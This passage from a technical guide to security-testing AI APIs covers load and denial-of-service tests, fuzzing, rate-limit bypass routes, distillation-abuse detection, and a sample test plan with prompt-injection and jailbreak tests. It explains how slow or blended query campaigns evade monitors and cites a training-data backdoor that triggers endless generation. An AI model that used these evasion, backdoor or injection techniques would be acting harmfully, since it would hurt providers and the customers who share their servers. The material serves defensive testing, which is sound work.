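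The laboratory can borrow two measures, the over-generation factor and the stall rate, from *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), a benchmark that compares such attacks using queries alone. For an endpoint, the tester could define the over-generation factor as the answer's length divided by the usual length for that kind of request, and the stall rate as the share of answers that stop only because they hit the cap.

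A model can also have this weakness built in. In one study described in the 2026 survey, researchers poisoned less than 1% of the training data, and the model then generated text endlessly whenever its input contained a trigger. The trigger worked every time and still worked after later safety training. A provider that builds on someone else's open model is unlikely to find an unknown trigger by testing, but it can check that the server stops every answer at the cap.

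There is less evidence from real attacks. OWASP's 2025 entry cites one denial-of-service incident, at Sourcegraph, which makes code search tools, and the incident's title also mentions "API Limits Manipulation". Every calculation above assumes that the limits hold, so the laboratory should check who can change a key's limits and whether a stolen staff credential would be enough to do so.

### Baseline and measures

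The laboratory needs a copy of the service and permission from everyone whose equipment carries the load. It first replays a realistic mix of requests at the usual rate, without an attack, and records the five measures below. The limits on these measures are examples of what the provider and the laboratory might agree on in advance. They apply during a simulated attack that uses ten API keys to send the most resource-intensive requests the platform allows.

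| Measure | Meaning | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Delay before the answer starts, for 99% of normal requests | 2 seconds |
| 99th-percentile latency | Time within which 99% of normal requests finish, for answers of 200 tokens | 10 seconds |
| Error rate for normal clients | Share of honest requests that fail or time out | 0.5% |
| Cost per request | What the provider spends on the most expensive permitted request | No more than the customer pays |
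| Time to recover | Time from the end of the attack until normal clients are back within 10% of the baseline | 5 minutes |

Averages would hide most of the damage. If 98 customers wait one second and two wait a minute, the average is about 2.2 seconds, which no customer experienced. Percentiles show the long waits but need many requests. Only ten of 1,000 requests are slower than the 99th percentile, so 10,000 per run is better.

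The way the test program sends requests can also hide a slowdown. Suppose a server normally answers in 0.1 seconds but freezes for ten seconds during a 100-second test. A program that waits for each answer before sending the next request records about 900 fast answers and one slow one, and reports a 99th percentile of 0.1 seconds. A program that sends ten requests a second without waiting sends 100 during the freeze, and reports a 99th percentile of about nine seconds. Real customers don't wait for each other, so the tester should use the second method.

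### Profile of cost by request type

Next the laboratory sends each type of request alone to an idle copy and measures the resources it uses. The table continues the example, with the added assumption that the platform can read 200,000 prompt tokens a second. The third column shows how long each request would occupy the whole platform at full efficiency.

| Request | Tokens read / written | Seconds of full capacity | Cache memory |
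|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, short answer | 50 / 10 | 0.00075 | 0.03 GB |
| Short question, long answer | 50 / 8,000 | 0.4 | 4.2 GB |
| Short question, long hidden reasoning, short answer | 50 / 8,000 | 0.4 | 4.2 GB |
| Long document, short answer | 100,000 / 10 | 0.5 | 52 GB |

One of the first two requests costs more than 500 times as much as the other. If the platform costs €0.10 a second to run, the provider pays four cents for the long answer and five cents for the long document.

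If the token quota counted only generated text, a client could use one key to send 60 long documents a minute and consume only 600 of its 40,000 tokens. The platform would spend 30 seconds of every minute processing them. A quota that also counted the prompt would reject the first document. The laboratory should therefore build its attack from the permitted request that takes the most processing time, which may not be the one that generates the most text. It should repeat the profile for images and audio.

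### Ramp to saturation

The laboratory then raises the load in steps until the platform can't keep up. Each step has to last longer than the longest answer, which takes 160 seconds here, because requests accumulate for that long before the server is under the step's full load. Steps of only a minute will overestimate the capacity.

Delay usually climbs well before the platform is full. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests arriving at random,

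average time in the system = time to process one request / (1 − share of capacity in use)

At 50% of capacity, a request takes twice as long as on an idle server. At 80% it takes five times as long, and at 95% it takes 20 times as long. A server that batches requests doesn't follow these figures exactly, but its delays tend to rise in a similar curve. An attacker can therefore cause long delays by pushing the platform into the steep part of the curve, without using all of its capacity.

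The ramp should end with a long run at saturation. ETSI TS 104 033, a May 2026 specification for the computing platforms that host AI applications, recommends that platforms monitor the temperature and power of their AI processors and, when readings look abnormal, reduce the processors' performance or move the work elsewhere. These measures prevent damage but also lower capacity, and a five-minute test might finish before they start.

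### A few costly clients among normal ones

The most informative test combines the normal traffic from the baseline with a few hostile keys that stay within every limit, and the laboratory measures only the effect on normal clients. In this invented example, normal traffic uses 12,000 tokens a second, each hostile key uses its full quota of 40,000 tokens a minute, and each run has 10,000 normal requests.

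| Hostile keys | Capacity demanded | Time to first token (99%) | Latency (99%) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.8 s | 5.1 s | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | 1.0 s | 5.6 s | 0% |
| 6 | 80% | 1.6 s | 6.9 s | 0.1% |
| 10 | 93% | 6.4 s | 14 s | 1.2% |
| 15 | 110% | 38 s | 55 s | 21% |

The endpoint fails the agreed criterion at ten keys, even though 7% of the platform's capacity is unused. The provider could buy more hardware, or lower the quota, though a lower quota also hurts honest customers. A cheaper option is to change how the server picks requests from the queue, so that customers take turns and hostile requests wait mostly behind one another. The laboratory would then rerun the ten-key test.

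How many keys to use depends on how easily an attacker can get them, which the test of the rate limits has to establish.

This scenario has been reported in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In April 2026, Zyz3366 (2026), a user of the vulnerability database VulDB, reported in *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service* that some requests within vLLM's own limits could severely slow down other customers' requests on the same server, and that several at once could keep those customers locked out. vLLM's documentation warns that one of the settings involved can be dangerous, but Zyz3366 argued that it doesn't make clear that permitted values can cause these problems.

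OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 5.5 out of 10 and rates its effect on availability as low. These ratings fit badly with the report. The score describes the software in general, but the harm falls on whoever shares a server with the attacker, so a provider with many customers on each server should measure the harm rather than rely on the score. When the entry appeared in May, an exploit was public and the vLLM project had not yet accepted the fix.

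### Malformed inputs

The laboratory uses malformed inputs to test for crashes rather than slowness, and fuzzing is a good way to generate them. It sends requests that are too long, incomplete or of the wrong type, and requests with settings at the limits of what the API permits. It also disconnects partway through a response to check whether the server stops processing the abandoned request.

The server passes if it rejects each bad request quickly and answers an ordinary request sent straight afterwards in the usual time. In its problem statement, ETSI suggests a similar test, which checks that unexpected inputs don't cause a system to malfunction or become unavailable.

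Three other published vLLM flaws show what to look for:

- In CVE-2025-61620, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026), a client could supply its own template for formatting a conversation, and a malicious one used so much processor time or memory that the server stopped responding to anyone else.
- In CVE-2025-62426, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026), any authenticated user could deny service with a chat request or with a request that only splits text into tokens.
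- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a crafted set of requests that crashes the engine, the part of vLLM that does the computation. All clients lose the service until the engine restarts. The flaw lies in speculative decoding, a feature that drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them.

The OSV entries link to fixes for the two 2025 flaws, so the tester should first find out which version the endpoint runs. The token-splitting request is worth testing on any server, because it generates no text and so doesn't count against a quota on output tokens. A tester who concentrates on the main chat function could easily miss it.

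The CVE-2026-54234 attack works through a combination of requests, so a fuzzer that sends them one at a time and waits for each answer would miss the flaw. The laboratory should send some malformed requests in parallel and cancel others while they run. It should also switch on the same optional features as the live service, because a test copy without speculative decoding would not have this flaw.

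### A failed dependency

An endpoint relies on other services, and an attacker may find one of them easier to overload than the model. The laboratory switches off or slows down each service in turn and observes the endpoint under normal load.

For the LLM platform, the most important case is the second model that filters prompts or answers. If this filter stops responding, the endpoint can either reject every request or let requests through unchecked. Overloading the filter would then either take down the whole service or let through the prompts it used to block. The provider has to choose between these behaviours deliberately, and the laboratory then checks that the endpoint behaves as intended. It also tests the endpoint when the filter is slow but still responding, since many systems handle a complete failure better than a delay.

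The shop's assistant depends on the platform. ETSI suggests in its guide that a chatbot should switch to a backup provider or a local model when its usual provider fails, and otherwise fall back to scripted messages. The backup model needs its own prompt-injection tests, because an attacker who can knock out the main provider can force the assistant onto the backup. If the backup is more vulnerable to injection, the attacker can use denial of service as the first step in a refund fraud. Scripted messages are the safest fallback against prompt injection, but less useful than a model.

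### Recovery

Finally, the laboratory stops the attack and measures how long normal clients remain affected. A queue can prolong the disruption. Suppose an attacker uses three keys without a quota to request 24,000 tokens a second for ten minutes, on top of the 12,000 that honest customers need. The platform produces 20,000, so the backlog grows by 16,000 tokens a second and reaches 9.6 million. After the attack, the platform has 8,000 tokens a second of spare capacity to clear the backlog, which takes another 20 minutes. The ten-minute attack has therefore disrupted service for half an hour, and the endpoint fails the five-minute criterion.

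Limiting the queue shortens the time needed to clear the backlog. If the platform accepts at most 30 seconds of queued work, or 600,000 tokens, the backlog clears in 75 seconds. The limit also makes the platform turn away some honest customers during the attack, which raises the error rate. OWASP recommends both timeouts and limits on queued actions, and the laboratory should test them together. A timeout saves no computation if the server keeps working on the answer after the customer stops waiting.

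Automatic retries can make recovery slower still, or prevent it. Many client programs resend a failed request, perhaps up to three times. If every request times out after the server has done most of the work, demand from legitimate users can rise from 12,000 tokens a second towards 48,000. The platform then stays overloaded after the attack ends. A load test would miss this if its simulated legitimate clients never retried, so they should follow the retry rules of the provider's official software.

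After a crash, the server has to reload the model before it can answer, and ETSI notes in its guide that a model may need a warm-up to reach its best performance. The laboratory should therefore time recovery until the normal clients' measures are back near the baseline, not just until the first successful answer. In TS 104 033, ETSI recommends a safe mode that runs a minimal set of tasks after an attack, including a procedure that returns the platform to a predefined normal state. If the provider has a safe mode, the laboratory can trigger and time it.

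This part of the test has the strongest basis in EN 304 223, because provision 5.2.2-5 requires Developers and System Operators to test their incident and recovery plans. The provider's staff should therefore perform the recovery from the written plan while the laboratory times it.

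## How are rate limits and abuse detection tested?

Several of the earlier results depend on how many queries an attacker can send. The fraud model passed its adversarial test only at 50 queries per payment, and the LLM platform failed its load test once ten hostile keys were active. ETSI's example of a control under provision 5.2.2-2 is a limit on access rate, and Sotiropoulos's guide adds a gateway and monitoring for unusual use. The laboratory now has to test these controls.

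### Whether the limit holds on every route

A limit of 60 requests a minute is unclear unless the provider specifies what it counts and whom it applies to. The provider should do so in the IXIT, its description of how it meets each provision. The laboratory then looks for routes that the limit doesn't cover.

| The limit covers | What the laboratory does | What a badly built limit allows |
|---|---|---|
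| Key | Sends 600 requests through one key at almost the same moment | More than 60 answers, because the gateway reads its counter before updating it |
| User | Creates five keys for one user and uses them all at once | 300 requests a minute |
| Organisation | Adds ten users to one customer's account | A full allowance for each new user |
| Address | Runs 20 accounts from one computer | 20 full allowances, and no sign that the accounts belong together |
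| Region | Sends one key's requests to three data centres | 180 requests a minute, if each data centre keeps its own count |
| API version | Repeats the test on older versions and on other names for the same model | No limit at all, if an old version bypasses the gateway |
| Streaming | Starts ten long answers when the key's token quota is nearly used up | Ten complete answers, because the server counts tokens only at the end |
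| Batch | Uploads one file with 1,000 prompts | 1,000 answers for one request |

These gaps multiply. A customer with five keys and three regions could send 900 requests a minute under a limit of 60.

The laboratory should also send 55 requests a minute for an hour and check that the gateway rejects none of them. Rate limits per IP address need particular care, because thousands of students may share a university's few addresses and an attacker can rent thousands of home connections.

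### What a limit buys

An attacker who needs N queries, and has k accounts that may each send r requests a minute, needs

N / (r × k) minutes

With a limit of 60 queries a minute per account, one million queries take about 11.6 days from one account, 28 hours from ten, under three hours from 100, and 17 minutes from 1,000. The delay therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to obtain accounts.

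The laboratory can also measure how many accounts an attacker could open. With the provider's permission, it spends a fixed time and budget opening accounts with the same card, phone number or computer until something stops it. The test should include any special programmes, because Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the routes that fraudsters exploited most. If the laboratory can open ten accounts in an afternoon, the LLM platform's failure at ten hostile keys is a realistic threat.

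Abuse detection determines much of an attack's cost, because the attacker has to replace each banned account. Suppose an account costs €2 to set up. If the provider bans each account after 10,000 queries, one million queries take 100 accounts and cost €200. If it bans them after 500 queries, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts and pays €4,000. The rate limit doesn't affect this cost, but it determines how long the attack takes.

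### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Attackers who search for an adversarial example send long runs of nearly identical queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes detecting these runs by storing each query as a list of numbers and measuring how close each new query is to the nearest stored ones. If they are too close, the provider can reject the query or ban the account.

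The detector easily caught the best attacks of the time. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that disguises the similarity between queries, and reported that the defence still worked. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the detector flagged only a small share of an attack's queries, partly because it cleared its memory after each detection. An attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight's method did much better, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) credits it with cutting the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

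Adaptive attackers have since got past Blacklight too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several of these attacks. One adds random changes to its queries, others alter image features that Blacklight doesn't compare well, and the paper introduces a simple one based on the Boundary Attack. It proposes a detector that also looks for patterns over time in the model's answers.

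Honest customers also send similar queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare queries one pair at a time for flagging harmless ones that happen to be alike. This would be a serious problem for the fraud API, where a streaming service might submit 100,000 payments of €9.99 on the first of the month.

### Judging a whole set of queries

Someone copying a model may never send two similar queries, so other detectors look at all of an account's queries together. PRADA (2019) checks whether the distances between them follow the bell curve expected of honest use. SEAT (2021) looks for an unusual number of similar pairs. Researchers built both for image models.

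*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested the original methods on text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is about as good as random guessing. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

Their own detector compares a window of 1,500 recent queries with past honest traffic. It computes

average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

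The result is near zero when the two sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions, and rises as they diverge. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest traffic with other honest traffic, so it needs no examples of attacks. The table compares this method with the older methods that Liu and colleagues adapted to the same task, and with Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a data point is.

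| Detector | False alarms | Caught when 5% of the window is hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The method needs a lot of traffic. In a smaller test where 5% of the queries in each window were hostile, it caught 74.4% of attacks in windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% in windows of 100. The legitimate traffic used to test it came mostly from datasets that each covered one narrow task, such as film reviews, whereas real customers of an LLM platform send far more varied queries.

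In a test on one dataset, an attacker who chose queries to resemble honest ones cut detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

Past traffic is a risky reference for a detector because it may already contain an attack. When 5% of the reference queries were hostile, the contaminated mixture became the detector's baseline, so it flagged 62.7% of honest windows and only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of queries were hostile.

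### Groups of accounts

An attacker with many accounts can make each one look ordinary. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a provider can still detect the group from the queries alone. Khilar replaced 50 of a week's users in real chat logs with 50 attacking accounts of normal volume, and scored each week with and without the attack. Monitors that judged one account at a time detected almost nothing.

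The table shows results for two detectors that look for groups of accounts, tested on 17 weeks of data not used to design them. The simpler one scores how tightly a group concentrates on a topic. The other checks whether accounts deviate from normal traffic in the same direction, even if only slightly.

| What the 50 accounts send | Simpler detector | Direction detector |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a training dataset | 86% | 100% |
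| The same, with half replaced by ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, picked to be useful and hard to notice | 0% | 4% |
| No attack (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

In a separate test, an honest team ran a maths benchmark from ten accounts, and the two detectors flagged it 87% and 100% of the time. The detectors respond to coordinated changes of subject, which customers also produce when they evaluate models before buying.

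The conditions also favoured the defender, because attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught attacks and kept false alarms low. When the attack grew slowly during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold, the direction detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%.

The attacker trained a small model on the collected answers, and campaigns that evaded every detector improved it at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. This result rests on one small model and one maths test. It also assumes that attackers have to find or write convincing prompts, which a company that forwards its own customers' questions doesn't have to do. If that traffic matches ordinary use closely enough, no monitor that sees only queries can distinguish the two.

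### The campaigns that AI companies have reported

In 2026, AI developers began to publish figures on other companies' campaigns to distil their models. The figures below are Anthropic's. The February figures are in the post mentioned above, Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports the June claim, and the rest are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The last column is calculated by division.

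| Disclosed | Accused company | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Unknown, as no period is given |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million in 45 days | More than 25,000 | 26 |
| September | Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 860 |
| September | Moonshot, one operation | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | 6 |
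| September | Zhipu | Over 3 million in ten days | 273 | 1,100 |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | 13 |

A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 86,400 a day, and on average none of these accounts came near that. The highest average, Zhipu's, was about 1.3% of the limit, assuming the 273 accounts sent all the traffic. Even with 8,000 tokens in every answer, that rate would use only 15% of the 40,000 tokens a minute in the capacity example. Whatever limits Anthropic had, a rate limit loose enough for ordinary customers would probably not have stopped any of these campaigns on its own.

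Anthropic says it noticed the February campaigns through a combination of signals. Prompts with the same structure arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some accounts synchronized their traffic and shared payment methods, and request data matched the public profiles of senior staff at one of the accused companies. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

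In the September report, Alibaba's requests all carried a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Khilar says this is how the accounts were linked. A shared template is easy to find. Other operations were better hidden. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has lobbied for export controls against China. Its figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. In June it claimed more than 25,000 accounts, but its September report, which covers part of the same period, describes one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second of unstated size. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns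 targeting its Claude models* (2026). China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI also did so in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It is unclear how much of the agencies' evidence came from the AI developers.

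Even if every figure in the disclosures is right, they can't show how well detection works, because nobody can count the campaigns that went unnoticed. A laboratory can measure a detection rate only if it knows how many attacks there were.

### A seeded test

In a seeded test, the laboratory runs attacks, called probe campaigns, and checks which ones the provider detects. The provider can insert most of them into recordings of real traffic, as Khilar did. A detection counts only if the alarm sounds when the campaign is present and not when it is absent. The recordings contain customers' prompts, so the test should run on the provider's systems.

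The laboratory should also run one or two campaigns on the live service, because a recording can't show whether staff act on an alarm. The staff who handle alarms shouldn't know the dates, but one or two managers should, so that nobody reports the test as a crime.

Campaign speed is the most important thing to vary. In the invented example below, each campaign tries to collect 100,000 useful answers, and the laboratory inserts each type of campaign into 20 different weeks.

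| Campaign | Accounts | Queries per account per day | Detected, out of 20 | Median useful answers collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Medium | 100 | 500 | 17 | 22,000 |
| Slow | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 100,000 |
| Slow, with as many ordinary queries added | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 100,000 |

The last column counts an undetected campaign as having collected everything. If the six slow campaigns that the provider detected had collected 31,000 answers on average, a reader who saw only that average could conclude that the provider stops slow attacks less than a third of the way through, when it usually doesn't stop them at all.

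The number of answers an attacker collects before detection matters more than the detection rate. In the distillation example, 10,000 answers gave the student eight of the nine points it could gain from 100,000. The provider detected 17 of the 20 medium campaigns, but typically after 22,000 answers, when the student had little more to gain. Khilar's results look similar. The simplest campaign triggered an alarm in its first week, after about 1,640 queries, but by then the student had gained 8.8 points, more than half of what 10,000 queries would have given it.

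Detecting 20 out of 20 campaigns is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 86%. Honest traffic is similar within a week, so testing more campaigns in the same weeks would add less information than testing the same number over more weeks. Khilar had no false alarms in 960 windows during development. If the windows were independent, the rule of three would put the false alarm rate below 0.3%, but they came from only 24 weeks, so he puts the upper limit at about 12%.

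The laboratory should design some campaigns around the signals the provider uses to detect abuse. The US agencies advise watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, and for usage that is high for the subscription price. The laboratory should run one campaign with both features to check that the alarm works, and one with neither to see how much the provider depends on them. Another campaign should begin while the provider is still collecting its reference traffic, because both Khilar's and Liu and colleagues' detectors were vulnerable at that stage.

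For the fraud API, the laboratory can reuse the searches from the adversarial test as probe campaigns, running them once through a single key and once spread over many keys.

### False alarms and base rates

The third result of a seeded test, after the detection rate and the answers collected, is the number of honest customers flagged. As with the prompt filter, a small error rate can produce a lot of them. If a share b of accounts belong to attackers, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of honest accounts, then

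share of flags that are right = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

Khilar gives the example of 50 attacking accounts among 100,000, which makes b 0.05%. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of them.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Attackers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

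A detector with a 1% false alarm rate can flag 22 honest accounts for every abusive one. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, the laboratory would need to test about 30,000 accounts known to be honest without the detector flagging any of them.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated weekly checks. At Khilar's measured rate of 1.8% a week, the chance of at least one in 16 weeks is 1 − 0.982^16, or 25%, and he observed about a quarter.

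A second, independent check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose reviewers look at the payment details of all 1,045 accounts flagged in the first row, and again flag 90% of the attackers and 2% of the honest customers. About 40 attackers and 20 honest customers remain, so two thirds of the flags are correct. The calculation fails if the two checks make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag an honest company whose staff share one payment card and run a benchmark together.

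The provider's response to a flag should depend on the share of flags that are right. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If 4% of flags are right, nearly all the altered answers would go to honest customers, who wouldn't know that anything was wrong. Asking for proof of identity does less harm. Anthropic can require this when it sees signs of abuse, and bans accounts that fail. The laboratory should count the honest customers who give up at the identity check, because the provider loses them too.

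Anthropic says that after it banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. The laboratory should therefore test what a ban achieves by keeping some accounts in reserve, switching to them after the first ban, and recording how many more answers it collects before the provider detects the activity again.

Khilar suggests that providers could gather evidence by slowing down a flagged group at random times and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with automatic backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The test took 12 weekly rounds.

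## What should the test plan for an AI API contain?

A test plan sets the query budgets and thresholds before testing starts. ETSI says its guide can help implementers develop a test plan, but the guide doesn't include one. The plan below is for the LLM platform, and all its details, including the budgets and thresholds, are examples.

### Scope

The plan first identifies the system to which the verdict will apply.

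| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, identified by the hash of its weights |
| Filters | Prompt filter 12 and output filter 9, with the score at which each one blocks |
| Inputs | Text, images and audio |
| Settings | Answers of up to 8,000 tokens, with log-probabilities and reasoning traces off |
| Tools | The platform's own web search, plus simulated customer tools such as email and refunds |
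| Regions | All three data centres |
| Keys | Trial, standard and partner keys, with the limits of each |
| Left out | Theft by staff, poisoning of the training data |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to release hashes for the model components they give to others, and ETSI suggests that the LLM platform also keep a hash of each version internally. The hash covers only the weights, so the plan records the filters and settings separately.

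An API key that allows image inputs gives an attacker a second type of input to exploit, even if the key's owner only ever sends text. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires Developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need, and ETSI suggests offering one API for text and others for more advanced inputs. If the platform separates its APIs this way, the laboratory tests each one and checks that the text API rejects images.

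The plan can leave out poisoning only as long as the platform doesn't train on customers' requests. If it did, an attacker could corrupt the model through the API.

### Attackers, budgets and knowledge

| Attacker | What the attacker has | Budget in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile customer | One standard key and the public documentation | 100 attempts per case |
| Outsider | No key, but text in an email, web page or file that an assistant reads | 100 attempts per case |
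| Competitor | Many standard keys and a current open model | 10,000 answers to train a copy, 2.6 million queries to find the hidden size |
| Saboteur | Ten standard keys | One hour at full quota |
| Spying customer | A key in a different organisation | 20 cache tests per region |

At 60 requests a minute, one key can send 2.6 million queries in 30 days. The ten keys are based on the assumption that the laboratory managed to open ten accounts in an afternoon.

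Provision 5.1.3-1 requires a threat analysis, and this plan needs either a test for each threat in it or a written reason for not having one. The plan has no test for membership inference because the reference models would cost too much and the test for memorised records covers the data most at risk.

The laboratory runs the prompt attacks both with only the knowledge a customer would have and with full knowledge of the filters. The verdict depends on the first set of results, but the report gives both because a former employee could reveal how the filters work.

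### The tests

EN 304 223 contains no thresholds, so every figure in the fifth column is the platform's own choice.

| Test | Provision | Method | Measure | Pass threshold | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to the model | 5.2.2-1 | Call every API version, region and model name, documented or not | Routes that bypass the gateway | 0 | Addresses and responses |
| Direct attacks | 5.1.2-2 | 200 cases with 100 adaptive attempts each, a third of them using images or audio | Cases with at least one success | 10% | Prompts, answers, labels from the judge and from people |
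| Indirect injection | 5.1.2-2, 5.2.5-4.1 | 200 cases with simulated tools, 100 adaptive attempts each | Cases with at least one success | 10% | The same, plus all tool calls |
| Refusals | None, a control for the two tests above | 2,000 ordinary requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble attacks | Share refused in each set | 1% and 5% | Requests, answers, labels from people |
| Distillation | 5.2.5-4 | Train a student on 10,000 of the endpoint's answers and a control on free ones | Student's lead on held-out tasks | 4 points | Scores, training settings, deletion record |
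| Hidden size | 5.2.5-4 | Collect logits through every permitted combination of settings | Sudden drop at the true size | No drop | Queries and calculations |
| Memorised records | 5.2.5-4 | Try to extract canaries planted before training | Canaries completed, out of 50 planted once | 0 | Prompts, and hashes of the matches |
| Shared cache | 5.2.1-4 | Four-request test between two organisations | Tokens read across organisations | 0 | Token counts and times |
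| Limits | 5.2.2-2 | Exceed each limit by key, user, organisation, region and streaming | Requests answered above the limit | 5% | Gateway log |
| Costly clients | 5.1.2-2, 5.2.2-2 | Ten keys at full quota among normal traffic | Time to first token (99%) and error rate for normal clients | 2 seconds and 0.5% | Load script and raw timings |
| Malformed requests | 5.1.2-2 | 100,000 fuzzed requests, some in parallel | Crashes | 0 | Each request that caused a fault |
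| Recovery | 5.2.2-5 | Crash the server while staff follow the written plan | Time until normal service | 5 minutes | Timeline and staff notes |
| Seeded campaigns | 5.2.2-2, 5.4.2-2 | 20 fast, 20 medium and 20 slow campaigns in recorded traffic | Median answers collected at each speed, and honest accounts flagged | 10,000 and 0.1% | Campaign dates and alarms |
| Logging | 5.4.2-1 | Look up 1,000 test requests in the log | Share with a complete entry | 100% | Log extracts |
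| Vulnerability reports | 5.2.2-4 | Send a real finding through the public channel, unannounced | Time to a useful reply | 48 hours | Correspondence |

The last row is included because provision 5.2.2-4 requires a published policy for people who report weaknesses, and the policy helps only if somebody reads the reports. The 48 hours come from ETSI's example of a small organisation that promises to respond within that time.

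The tests for distillation, hidden size and memorised records are based only on a recommendation, provision 5.2.5-4, so the platform could omit them if it gave a reason.

The seeded campaigns also raise a privacy problem. ETSI suggests that the platform log usage metadata, but advises against logging chatbot users' full prompts unless the operator anonymises them or needs them to find a fault. Detectors that compare queries need more than metadata, so the platform could store a list of numbers calculated from each prompt and delete it after a few weeks, although the list can still reveal something about the prompt.

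ETSI's suggested tests for an LLM platform include adversarial robustness, model extraction, memorised data, jailbreaks and bias, but not load. ETSI suggests load testing only for a chatbot built on somebody else's model. This plan adds load testing and leaves out bias, which needs its own methods.

Guidance from OWASP and NIST mostly helps testers decide what to attack. ETSI's guide recommends OWASP's risk lists for language-model applications and for APIs, but OWASP has revised the first list since then, so the plan should state which edition it uses. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as the plan's list of attackers does. ETSI's guide also points to Dioptra, NIST's software platform for testing models. None of these specifies an acceptable success rate, so the plan needs its own thresholds.

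### Setting a threshold from the harm

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification also known as TS 104 008, requires whoever sets a pass threshold to justify it by the system's intended use and deployment context. One way to do that is to start from the loss that the platform would accept:

threshold = acceptable loss per year / (serious attacks per year × loss per successful attack)

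For indirect injection, suppose the platform expects determined fraudsters to attack 50 of its customers' shopping assistants each year. A fraudster who finds a working text collects 20 refunds of €200 before anybody notices, or €4,000. If the platform accepts total losses of €20,000 a year, then

20,000 / (50 × 4,000) = 10%

With 200 cases, the decision rule from the section on verdicts gives a PASS if attackers break 12 or fewer, a FAIL if they break 28 or more, and INCONCLUSIVE in between.

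The shops lose this money, so the platform has to count their losses. If it counted only, say, €400 in compensation per case, the formula would give a threshold of 100%, and every endpoint would pass. The threshold also depends heavily on a guess about the number of attacks a year. It would be 20% with 25 attacks and about 3% with 150. The platform should publish the calculation with the threshold so that customers can put in their own numbers.

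The endpoint may well fail at the 10% threshold. In the 2026 competition on indirect injection, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of the scenarios, although participants made about 500 attempts per model and scenario, not 100. If the endpoint fails, the platform shouldn't raise the threshold, but it can reduce the harm a successful attack would cause. If its standard refund tool capped automatic refunds at €50, a successful fraudster would get €1,000, and the same formula would give a threshold of 40%.

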